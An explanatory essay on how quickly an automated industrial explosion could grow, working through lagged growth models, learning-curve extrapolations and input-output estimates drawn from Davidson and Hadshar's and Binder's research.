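# How much better robots and factories could speed up an industrial explosion

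## Building more of the same machines and building better ones

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast physical growth in which automated industry builds more automated industry. Robots would staff the mines, steel mills and machine shops that produce more robots, machines and factories. Industry today can make almost everything a factory needs except the people who run it, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) treats this as the main limit on growth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that extra factories are of little use without spare workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remaining investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If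 machines could do all the work, output could be invested in more capacity, which would produce more output, and growth would compound.

Such an economy could speed up both by building more lathes, cranes, power stations and robots to existing designs and by improving the designs, so that the next lathe takes less steel and machine time to make, or cuts metal twice as fast. Building more of the same machines gives steady growth, because twice as many machines make twice as many new ones, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. Better designs shorten the doubling time. In the simplest case described in Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), the growth rate stays constant if technology does, and doubles if robots become twice as easy to make.

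### A factory that makes factories

Suppose it would cost $1 billion to replace a factory's capital, the durable things it uses to make other things, which here are its buildings, machines and robots. Suppose also that it makes only parts for more factories like itself, worth $700 million a year after subtracting the cost of its materials, energy and repairs. Its yearly output per unit of capital is then 0.7. Its payback time, the time it takes to produce as much as went into building it, is 1 ÷ 0.7 years, or about 17 months.

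The stock of factories doubles in less than its payback time, because new equipment starts producing before the old has paid for itself. If every new machine went to work the moment it left the line, the stock would grow at a rate of 0.7 per year, meaning that the amount being added per year at any moment would be 0.7 times the existing stock. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or just under 12 months. Davidson and Hadshar use a cruder rule, in which a factory with $1 billion of capital and $1 billion of yearly output doubles the stock in a year. That year is actually the payback time. With continuous reinvestment the doubling would take a little over eight months, though the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

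The imaginary factory that makes factories stands for a whole chain of industries that can jointly reproduce themselves, since a machine shop needs steel, the steel mill needs ore and electricity, and the power station needs machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates from US industrial statistics that copying existing designs with automated labour would double such a chain in roughly a year. Rough estimates by Davidson and Hadshar also give about a year, as does earlier work by Hanson, by Trammell and Korinek, and by the research organisation Epoch AI.

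### What a delay does to growth

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a new machine or plant and its first useful output. The average lag is shorter than the full building time because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to complete, the first concrete sits idle for six months and the last cable for almost no time, so the average lag is about three months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a building time of one to two years for most factories, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. An average lag of six months therefore corresponds to a building time of about a year, which is at the fast end of the usual range.

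A one-sector model, with a single kind of capital that makes more of itself, is enough to show what the lag costs. Call the stock of capital K, its yearly output per unit a, and the lag L. The capital that enters service at time t comes from output that the factories produced at time t − L, when the stock was smaller. The stock therefore grows by a·K(t − L) per year. Now look for a path of steady growth at rate g, so that K is proportional to exp(gt). Put this in on both sides, divide by K(t), and the condition becomes

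g = a · exp(−gL)

The factor exp(−gL) is the stock's size one lag ago as a fraction of its size now. Without a lag, it equals 1 and the growth rate is a. Since g appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and correct it repeatedly. If a = 0.7 per year and L = half a year, a first guess of g = 0.7 gives 0.49 on the right-hand side. Putting 0.49 back in gives 0.55, then 0.53, and the values settle at 0.536. The stock then doubles in 0.69/0.536 years, or about 15.5 months, compared with 12 months without the lag.

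The same procedure works for better machines and shorter lags:

| Yearly output per unit of capital (a) | Lag (L) | Growth rate per year (g) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none | 0.70 | 11.9 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 0.54 | 15.5 months |
| 0.7 | 0.6 months | 0.68 | 12.3 months |
| 7 | 6 months | 2.26 | 3.7 months |
| 70 | 6 months | 5.20 | 1.60 months |
| 7 | 0.6 months | 5.36 | 1.55 months |

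Making machines ten times as productive without changing the half-year lag shortens the doubling time from 15.5 months to 3.7, only about a fourfold gain. At the faster growth rate, the industrial stock of half a year ago was only a third of today's, so the capital arriving now comes from a much smaller base. Cutting the lag tenfold alone helps even less, because at baseline speed the lag adds only a few months to the doubling time. Making both changes shortens the doubling time by exactly ten times, to about a month and a half.

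Productivity and delay therefore have to improve together. Raising productivity a hundredfold with the old lag gives slightly slower growth than raising productivity tenfold and cutting the lag to a tenth. Even a thousandfold gain in productivity with the old lag leaves a doubling time of about 29 days. Once the product of a and L is large, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of a, so nearly all further speed has to come from shortening L. The rule that robots twice as easy to make double the growth rate also holds only if the lag halves. With a six-month lag, doubling a from 0.7 to 1.4 raises the growth rate by two-thirds, from 0.54 to 0.89.

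The model makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that all output goes into growth, but people would want to consume some of it. Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months if the economy reinvests only half. The model also has one type of machine with one lag, while a real economy has hundreds of industries, each with its own payback time and delays. Finally, it holds a fixed, so it ignores the time engineers need to produce a better design. A redesign that takes five years to perfect does little for an economy that doubles every year, because the economy will have doubled five times before the redesign is ready.

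### Where better design could shorten the doubling time

Design work can change a, L or both. Most proposals fall under seven headings, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a sense of scale for some of them.

- Simpler robots. Cheaper robots leave less to copy, but the room for gain may be small. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks, and in Binder's model even free robots and free computing raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. The risk lies more on the other side, since tenfold costs for both would cut the rate to 0.46.
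- Less capital per unit of output. A plant might need less steel, floor space and machinery for the same production. Construction and machinery together account for over a third of output in the fastest-growing economy that Binder's model allows, and robots for 1.4%, so a given percentage saved on buildings and machine tools goes much further than the same percentage saved on robots.
- Faster running. With labour free and no construction lag, moving existing plants from present operating hours to all 168 hours of the week cuts the doubling time in the same model from 1.1 years to half a year. That is a ceiling, because tools wear out and hot equipment has to cool. To go beyond it, designers would have to shorten the cycle time, the time one machine needs for one part or one step.
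- Shorter building and ramp-up times. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could plausibly bring factory construction down to three to six months. Ramp-up, the period between a plant's first saleable unit and its planned full output, adds a further wait.
- Shorter-lived equipment. In a stock that doubles every year, a machine's share of the total falls a thousandfold in ten years, so the extra material that makes it last for thirty buys very little. Lighter machines would be cheaper to copy, up to the point where replacing them eats the saving.
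- Smaller machines. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar cite bacteria, which copy themselves much faster than larger organisms do.
- New processes. Engineers could change the method as well as the machine, for instance by casting in one piece what workers now weld from many. At the far and disputed end of this range lies atomically precise manufacturing, the proposed making of large products with control over where each atom goes.

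Improving one of these can worsen another. A new process usually brings unfamiliar faults, so a plant that uses one may take longer to reach full output than a copy of an old plant would. If a redesign doubles a but also doubles the lag from six months to twelve, the doubling time in the one-sector model falls from 15.5 months to 11.9. It would fall to 9.3 months if the lag stayed the same, so the longer lag removes about two-fifths of the gain.

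### The assumption about AI, and the kind of evidence there is

Growth at the baseline rate requires only that AI and robots match human workers. The faster cases also assume AI engineers that are better than the best human designers and so numerous that design effort is no longer scarce. AI had not reached that level in late 2026. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 leading models on 85 professional tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering, and the best configuration earned a mean score of 50.6%. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested seven models on 1,301 tasks in professional design, simulation and manufacturing software, and the strongest scored 44.7 out of 100.

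The robots are also not ready yet. The average cost of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. But it is much harder to build a machine that can do a task hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory than one that can do it once.

No self-copying industrial base exists, so nobody can measure how fast one grows or how much better designs would speed it up. The published estimates are all indirect. Binder uses data on what US industries, which relied on human workers, bought from one another in 2017. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses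 show an industrial explosion is possible but do very little to establish how likely it is. That seems right, and the likelihood is even harder to judge for growth faster than the baseline, because the machines are then hypothetical as well as the economy.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has different weaknesses. Calculations based on energy needs, material needs and the way machines scale with size can put an upper limit on how fast industry could reproduce, but they don't show that anyone can design machines that reach it. Some machines in industrial history multiplied output many times over, but human engineers made those gains, often one product at a time and over years. Cost records and ramp-up times from actual factories capture delays that calculations tend to miss, though people managed those factories too. Experiments and engineering demonstrations, including parts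 and robots that AI systems have designed, come closer to testing the assumption itself, but most stop at a single object and never reach a production line. Atomically precise manufacturing has no production to observe, so the evidence consists of theoretical designs, laboratory work and the judgement of expert reviewers.

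## What learning curves predict

Machines tend to get cheaper as people make more of them. On a learning curve, the cost of one unit falls by a roughly fixed fraction each time the total number ever produced doubles. Economists also call this pattern Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer who reported it for aeroplanes in 1936. If robots and factories follow such a curve, an industrial explosion would speed itself up, because each batch of machines would cost less to build than the one before.

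In the notation of *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), the cost of a unit is

c = c₀ · (z / z₀)^(−α)

Here z is cumulative production, c₀ and z₀ are today's cost and cumulative production, and α measures how steep the curve is. Each doubling of z cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−α), so the cost halves after 1/α doublings. Wright's aeroplanes got about 20% cheaper with each doubling, so α was about 0.32 and the cost halved after roughly three doublings.

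### A first doubling time of about a year

To turn such a curve into a forecast, Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar need a starting speed, which they estimate in two ways. The first starts with US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so its payback time is about two years. (They print both figures in billions, but their source, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports trillions. The ratio is the same.) Slow factory construction would lengthen the payback time, as would the cost of human workers, which is very roughly half of the total. But automated factories could run day and night, and superhuman AI managers might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less.

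Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on their other estimate, which is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's productivity would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that robot makers can use existing factories, whose cost they spread over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, new factories have to pay for themselves in one year, so the factory cost per robot is ten times higher. The factories would also have to be built in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems raise the payback time to one or two years, and that replacing human engineers and managers with free AI labour brings it back to about one.

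Both estimates depend on rough corrections that happen to cancel, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The note's appendix ends with "a few years" instead of one. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled in about two.

### How many doublings halve the cost

The forecast also depends on the slope of the learning curve. No trustworthy learning curve exists for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar collect figures for other industries. The last column of the table converts their figures into the fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production.

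| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 | 50% |

They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. That range leaves out the slow end of their table, which includes chemicals and energy, and an industrial explosion would need plenty of both.

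The rows for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which studied research effort, not output. It found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The working-paper version gives 3.4 for the whole economy, which means that research effort has to double 3.4 times for productivity to double once. The figure of 0.2 for chips is the yearly fall in research productivity, 7%, divided by the yearly improvement in chips, 35%. Davidson and Hadshar apply these numbers to robots by assuming that robot research doubles whenever the robot population does. That kind of assumption is badly wrong for chips, because output of transistors has grown much faster than research on them. The chip curve would be far less steep if it were based on units made.

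Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study that tracked US firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input were rising. But a count of patents doesn't measure how much cheaper machines become, so the objection matters little for the slope of the learning curve.

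### Why the doublings add up to a finite time

Suppose that the stock of machines takes a year to double and that this time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years and multiply the stock by eight. The next three take a year and a half, the three after that nine months, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

The series has infinitely many terms but sums to six years. Taken literally, the stock becomes infinite at the end of the sixth year. With five doublings per halving instead of three, the sum is ten years, and with ten it is twenty. If the improvement arrives a little with every doubling instead of in a jump after every third, the six years shrink to just under five. Some physical limit has to stop the process, and the important question is how fast growth has become by then.

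Davidson and Hadshar assume that energy limits the number of robots. If humanoid robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each ran on 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be about 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000. The robot population could therefore grow by a factor of a billion, which takes about 30 doublings. The table shows the result for different slopes, starting from a doubling time of one year.

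| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Doubling time after 30 doublings | Time to complete all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 years |
| 3 | about 9 hours | 6 years |
| 5 | about 6 days | 10 years |
| 10 | about 6½ weeks | 17½ years |

The rows for one, three and five are their aggressive, median and conservative cases. The row for ten uses the slow end of their table of industries.

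The aggressive case is impossible, because no factory could double the robot population in less time than a robot arm needs to pick up a screw. Yet its slope is the only figure in the table that comes from robots. Either that slope is wrong or it can't last for 30 doublings, and the method can't be used to determine which. A learning curve fitted to past costs doesn't account for how long steel takes to cool or a truck takes to cross a country, so nothing in the formula stops the doubling time from falling to zero. The result also depends heavily on the slope. Going from ten doublings to one, the range the table of industries gives for chemicals alone, changes the final doubling time by a factor of more than a hundred million.

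Davidson and Hadshar base their top speed on fruit flies and rats, whose populations double in days or weeks, rather than on the extrapolation. They use the learning curve to argue that robots could reach that speed before the Earth fills up. In the slow row of the table, robots fall a little short of it.

### Where cheaper does not mean faster

The extrapolation treats halving the cost of machines as halving the doubling time, but the doubling time also depends on how long machines take to build. In the median case, machines end up a thousand times cheaper. In the one-sector model, a thousandfold gain gives a doubling time of 29 days if the build lag stays at half a year, rather than the nine hours the extrapolation implies. Builders may well get quicker with practice too, but a cost curve doesn't show by how much.

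The kinds of capital that improve most slowly may also limit the speed of an industrial explosion, which Davidson and Hadshar call a big uncertainty. If nine-tenths of the cost of new industrial capacity halves every three doublings and the remaining tenth halves only every ten, the total cost falls 75-fold after 30 doublings, compared with a thousandfold if all of it halved every three. The slowly improving part then makes up 93% of the remaining cost. If that part never improved, the total cost could never fall more than tenfold, and the doubling time would stay above five weeks.

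Some curves seem to flatten. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) cites forecasts by Baumgärtner and Farmer in which the cost of wind power approaches a floor of around $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power keeps getting cheaper and reaches $3 to $15 by 2050. An economy that could replace all its wind turbines with solar panels would avoid this floor, but it would need a similar substitute for every input whose cost stops falling.

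Starting the count at 100,000 humanoids also overstates how much learning remains. Humanoids consist of motors, gears, bearings and castings, which factories have made for over a century. Carmakers alone have built well over a billion cars. If that experience were worth as much as building a billion humanoids, only about 17 doublings would remain before the energy limit, and the median case would end at about eight days. Robot hands are newer, and manufacturers probably have more left to learn about making them, so the right starting count is somewhere between 100,000 and a billion.

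Industry as a whole has even less room to grow. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could rise by three to four orders of magnitude, or ten to thirteen doublings. If the stock of steel mills, power stations and machine tools grows in step with energy use, the median slope brings its doubling time down to between 17 and 37 days. I trust this range more than the nine hours for robots, since robots can't multiply for long without the rest of industry.

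### Experience, research or the passage of time

Under Wright's law, costs fall as production accumulates. Costs might instead fall by a fixed percentage each year, as research and general know-how advance regardless of production. This is a generalised Moore's law. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two laws on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. It fitted each law to the early part of a record, forecast the rest and measured the error. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

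The two laws are hard to tell apart because output in nearly every industry has grown exponentially. When cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law predicts that cost falls at the steady rate αg, and Moore's law also predicts a steady fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows mathematically that cumulative production, as a sum over many years, also smooths out the ups and downs in output that might have distinguished the laws. Nagy and colleagues point out that if solar panel production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. An industrial explosion would be an extreme case of such a speed-up, but their data contained too few speed-ups to show which law is right.

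Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If it keeps doubling every three years, however many robots there are, the 30 doublings take about nine years, starting from a one-year doubling time and ending with one of 46 days. Growth still accelerates, but the infinite series of doubling times no longer has a finite sum.

The Second World War offers a partial test, because battlefield needs drove US military output up very fast and then down again. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used this in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2020) to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. From three sets of records, they concluded that experience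 and a time trend each explain roughly half of the fall in costs, and the published version (2022) keeps that conclusion. The last two columns below convert their estimates for experience alone into the terms of the robot forecast.

| Wartime records | Share of the fall due to the time trend | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle (152 series) | 33% | 4.6 | 4 days |
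| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 54% | 9.4 | 40 days |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% | 18 | nearly 4 months |

Only the figure for working hours falls within Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five, and it is the least relevant of the three. Labour is nearly free in an industrial explosion, so a shipyard gains little by buying more cranes to save working hours. Thompson, whose study Lafond and colleagues review, found that extra capital explained most of the productivity gain in building Liberty ships, the standard wartime freighters.

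The other two estimates also have weaknesses. The unit-cost estimate uses only two dates per product, and in the contract-price estimate the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the equation includes a time trend. Wartime factories also mostly mass-produced fixed designs, so these records probably understate what a full redesign could do. Nobody knows what the time trend consists of. If it is mainly research done elsewhere, a large number of AI researchers could speed it up, and costs could fall quickly before many robots existed.

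More recent work has not settled the matter. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) mentions "strong dissenters" who favour Moore's law over Wright's, and notes that the two laws predicted roughly equally well in the wartime data.

### Whether a superintelligence would learn more from each machine

All of these curves measure how fast people learned. In the online discussion of the Forethought note, one commenter argued that a superintelligence should have a steeper curve, since it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice to find the same improvement. Davidson answered that learning ten times as much from each robot gives a one-time jump but doesn't make the curve steeper. If human-level designers would reach a one-month doubling time with 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach it with 10 billion.

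The formula supports his claim, given his assumption. Multiplying z by ten divides the cost by 10^α, but only once. If three doublings halve the cost, 10^α is about 2.15, so a doubling time of one year would drop to between five and six months and then shrink along the same path as before.

The commenter replied by asking whether ten-year-olds running a robot company would also need only ten times as many robots to match Tesla's costs. Davidson thought the children might instead get stuck much earlier, and that human engineers might likewise reach a plateau while a superintelligence continued along the same curve. He doubted that AI would have a permanently steeper curve, because its advantage per robot would then have to keep growing. If people need three doublings to halve the cost and AI needs two, then after 30 doublings AI would have to learn as much from one robot as people learn from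 about 30,000.

Such ratios may not be strange. The commenter pointed out that modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson granted that AI might find equally powerful new ways to develop technology, with an advantage of perhaps 10,000 to one, and that a gradual gain would look like a steeper curve. If the gain came all at once, it would make machines about 21 times cheaper on the three-doubling slope, which would cut a one-year doubling time to 17 days if construction could keep up.

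A little evidence suggests that the slope depends on who is doing the learning. Searle's 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding found that rates of cost reduction differed more between shipyards than between types of ship within one yard. That fits the commenter's view that ability changes the slope. But the records cover only a few years, and Davidson expects slopes to differ over short periods even if they converge later.

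## What industrial statistics say about the best existing methods

Economists can use government statistics on what industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with the methods of 2017, or of 1947, assuming no invention beyond the automation itself. These statistics are more concrete than a learning curve, which gives a rate of improvement but doesn't identify what would change inside a factory.

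### How to find the maximum growth rate

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its own product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, he came within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables, most recently for 2017. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

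The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady growth that such an economy can sustain. An invented economy with two industries, steel and machinery, shows the idea. Making $1 of machinery a year uses up $0.40 of steel and requires $0.60 worth of machines. Making $1 of steel a year requires $2 worth of machines and nothing else. A tenth of all machines wears out each year, and people consume nothing.

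If the machine makers produce x dollars a year, the steel mills have to produce 0.4x. The two industries together then need machines worth 0.6x + 2 × 0.4x = 1.4x. Each year's new machines have to replace the worn-out tenth and also enlarge the stock at the growth rate g, so

x = (0.1 + g) · 1.4x

The x cancels, and g = 1/1.4 − 0.1 = 0.61 a year. The economy doubles in between 13 and 14 months.

For several hundred industries, x becomes a list of outputs and the condition becomes x = Ax + Dx + gBx. Table A lists the materials and services each industry uses up, D lists the replacement of worn-out capital, and B lists the capital stock each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The maximum growth rate is the g for which some list of positive outputs satisfies the equation.

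Prices don't affect the calculated growth rate if each industry makes one uniform product. If steel doubled in price, a dollar of machines would use $0.80 of steel, but a dollar of steel would need only $1 of machines. Multiplying the two numbers still gives 0.8, and the growth rate is still 0.61. Dollar figures cause problems when one industry makes many different products, or when someone compares products from different decades.

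The maximum also requires the right mix of industries. In the example, steel output must be 40% of machinery output, and an economy that starts with too few machine makers has to build them first. In Binder's model of this transition, which starts from the present US economy, total production takes several years to double. Electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two.

### The rate with 2017 methods

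Binder's basic calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 industries and adds two more, one making robots and one running data centres. It assumes that plants work day and night, as they might in a war, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. With the cost of robots and computing included, the maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year. Higher mining and fuel costs lower it to 0.70, and delays then lower it to 0.59, which gives a doubling time of 14 months. If plants never stopped, the doubling time would be about nine months.

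Results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 of them, assuming free labour and using coarser tables of 45 industries. This gave the United States a rate of 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables at present operating hours. The choice of country and table therefore matters less than how the factories operate.

A bigger worry is that the fastest-growing economy would differ greatly from the one the statisticians surveyed. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Leontief's steel projection tested the method on an economy close to its existing mix of industries, so it provides little reassurance about one this different. A 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, raises a similar objection to predictions of explosive growth in general, which extrapolate models beyond the conditions in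 which anyone has seen them work.

One reader of Binder's first results suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because the chip industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, so extra chip plants could make up for long building times. But he was describing an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and he granted that his tables might not show a chip bottleneck within a broader sector. His reply seems reasonable for later doublings, but it doesn't settle how long the first few would take.

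### Changing the methods without inventing anything

American firms chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. In an industrial explosion, robots would make labour cheap, and capital would be scarce because every machine could be making more machines. In a later instalment of the series, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if managers chose again at these prices from methods that exist or once existed.

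The starting rate is 0.68 a year, a doubling in just over 12 months. It is higher than 0.59 mainly because the new calculation leaves out the rising cost of mining and fuel. The new calculation also treats delays in more detail, giving each industry its own lag based on the time it takes to make or build something, not on the length of the order book. A large transformer takes about three months to make, for example, although customers may wait years for one. Binder assumes that AI removes all the time spent on permits and cuts physical work to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated. Some delays remain because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip plant needs time before most of its chips work.

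Removing everything that exists only for human workers raises the rate to 0.88. Offices and shops account for the largest savings, followed by management and administrative services such as payroll. Mines would stop buying lunches, lorries would not need cabs, and factories would not need locker rooms or car parks. Binder takes a flat 10% off the cost of these vehicles and buildings. Both the 10% and the share of legal and accounting work that would disappear are guesses. Binder is still more confident in this change than in the other three, with good reason, because it requires no new equipment and no estimate of how managers respond to prices.

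#### Average plants and the best plants

US labour statistics suggest that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. AI managers could not close the whole gap, because some of it reflects location, pricing and errors in the data. Binder relies on a 2019 study by Bloom and colleagues, in which management, research, information technology and workers' education explained about a third of the differences in productivity between plants. He assumes that AI could close that third of the gap.

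The gain for growth is modest. Binder guesses that half of the improvement would save only labour, which is already cheap. The other half would let a typical factory make the same amount with about 6% less of every input, including machines. The result depends on this even split, for which he has no direct evidence.

#### Equipment that wears out sooner

Owning a machine for a year costs its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it wears out. Suppose a sturdy machine costs $1,000 and loses 3% of its value a year, while a flimsy one that does the same job costs $800 and loses 6%. At an interest rate of 5%, the sturdy machine costs $80 a year and the flimsy one $88. At 70%, the sturdy machine costs $730 a year and the flimsy one $608, about a sixth less.

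A rate of 70% is plausible here because in von Neumann's model the growth rate equals the rate of profit, according to the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought. An economy that grows by 70% a year therefore earns about 70% a year on its capital, so it makes no sense to tie up steel in parts that will still be usable in 2050.

How far designers could go is much less clear. Foundations have to carry their load and cables their current, however soon the owner plans to scrap them. Binder tried a uniform 10% cut in capital, which he considers conservative, and a more ambitious set of limits for each type of equipment. The more ambitious version raises the starting rate of 0.68 a year by up to about 0.17. Buildings and other structures account for about half of that gain. Computers could have much larger proportional savings, but they are too small a part of the capital stock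 to add even 0.005.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the ambitious limits. For each type of equipment, it listed the main parts, judged which had room for redesign and chose a single number. Binder acknowledges that no measurements of redesigned equipment support these numbers. He expects errors in individual items to matter less in the total, but that is true only if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

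#### More hands and fewer machines

Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for roughly 8%, or a twelfth, of the present wage. At that price, factory owners would have reason to use more labour and buy fewer labour-saving machines. How much their methods would change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift between labour and capital when the relative price changes. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms would use about 3.5 times as much labour per machine if labour became 12 times cheaper relative to machines. With an elasticity of zero, they couldn't switch at all.

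With Binder's central value, half of all industries cut their ordinary machinery and buildings per unit of output by more than half. This is the most speculative of the four changes. Economists measured the elasticity from small changes in wages, and Binder applies it to a fall of more than 90%. If a workshop replaces one lathe operator in ten when wages rise slightly, that is little evidence about whether it could run with half its lathes. Binder warns readers not to take these numbers too seriously.

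All four changes together bring the growth rate to 1.28 a year under the cautious assumption about short-lived equipment and 1.41 under the ambitious one, so the economy would double in about six months. Construction lags limit the gains, and so does the wait for the additional robots.

### Going back to older factories

Real factories that used more workers and fewer machines are better evidence than an economist's elasticity. The United States had many such factories in 1947, and input-output tables record what they bought. Binder calculated the maximum growth rate with free labour for several years since 1947 and found that it has more than halved. With robots doing the work, 1947 methods could have doubled the economy in less than half the time that 2017 methods would take.

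The result is surprising because American industry's output per worker rose greatly over those seventy years, but that gain came largely from giving each worker more and better machines. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five and needs much more machinery. The newer mill is better for an owner who pays wages. If robots can cheaply do the work of the other forty-five people, the older mill is better because the economy can copy it sooner.

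To see how much older methods could add, Binder imagines the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands, each with its own production methods. A computer program chooses the cheapest source for every good the islands can trade. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers. An island that makes aluminium has to use its own construction firms and lawyers, so the program can't combine the best features of different periods within an industry.

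Only 97 of the 398 industries make products that have stayed similar enough to compare. Aluminium and electricity, for example, haven't changed much, but an accountant's work has. The program mostly selects the oldest tables for heavy materials and the 1987 tables for machinery. The following table gives the results alongside those for modern methods, all including delays and the cost of robots.

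| Methods the economy may use | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12.2 months |
| The same, without offices, cabs and services for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Cheapest year's method for the most comparable goods, without offices, cabs and services for people | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Cheapest year's method for all 97 goods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment as well | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

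Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He doubts that existing or historical methods could push it much higher.

The row with 1.12 is the most reliable. It compares goods in tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and its only other change is to remove what people need. The last row also includes goods that Binder could compare only by inflation-adjusted sales value, and a machine tool from 1987 may not do the same job as one from 2017 that sold for the same adjusted price. The result also depends on how long crops and timber take to grow. Binder assumes 60 days for farming and 90 days for forestry, because loggers can harvest trees that are already standing. Allowing a year for biological growth changes the headline rates by 0.15 to 0.45. Trees take longer than a year to grow, so an economy that kept doubling would need a substitute for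 wood.

The data behind the historical decline have gaps too. Binder had no breakdown of industries' capital by type for 1947, so he combined that year's total with the 1963 breakdown. The fall of more than half over seventy years is probably too large for such gaps to explain, but its exact size is uncertain. The advantage of the old methods also depends on cheap robots. If robots and computing cost ten times Binder's estimate, replacing a worker would cost about 80% of the present wage, and there would be little reason to go back to a mill with fifty workers.

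### What engineers would have to aim for

An AI that continued the kind of progress manufacturers have made since 1947 might not shorten the doubling time at all, because it would design machines that need fewer operators when operators were no longer scarce. To speed up an industrial explosion, engineers would have to reduce the machinery, floor space and waiting time behind each unit of output, even if the new method took twice as many robot hours. Few human engineers have had a reason to try this in peacetime, so there may be easy improvements that nobody has looked for. This is a guess, since the tables cover only methods that somebody used.

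A preliminary 2026 draft by the economists Jones and Tonetti seems to give the opposite account of the same history. They find that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They also find that most growth came from giving machines more tasks. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, private businesses' total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) would have grown 87% less from 1950 to 2023.

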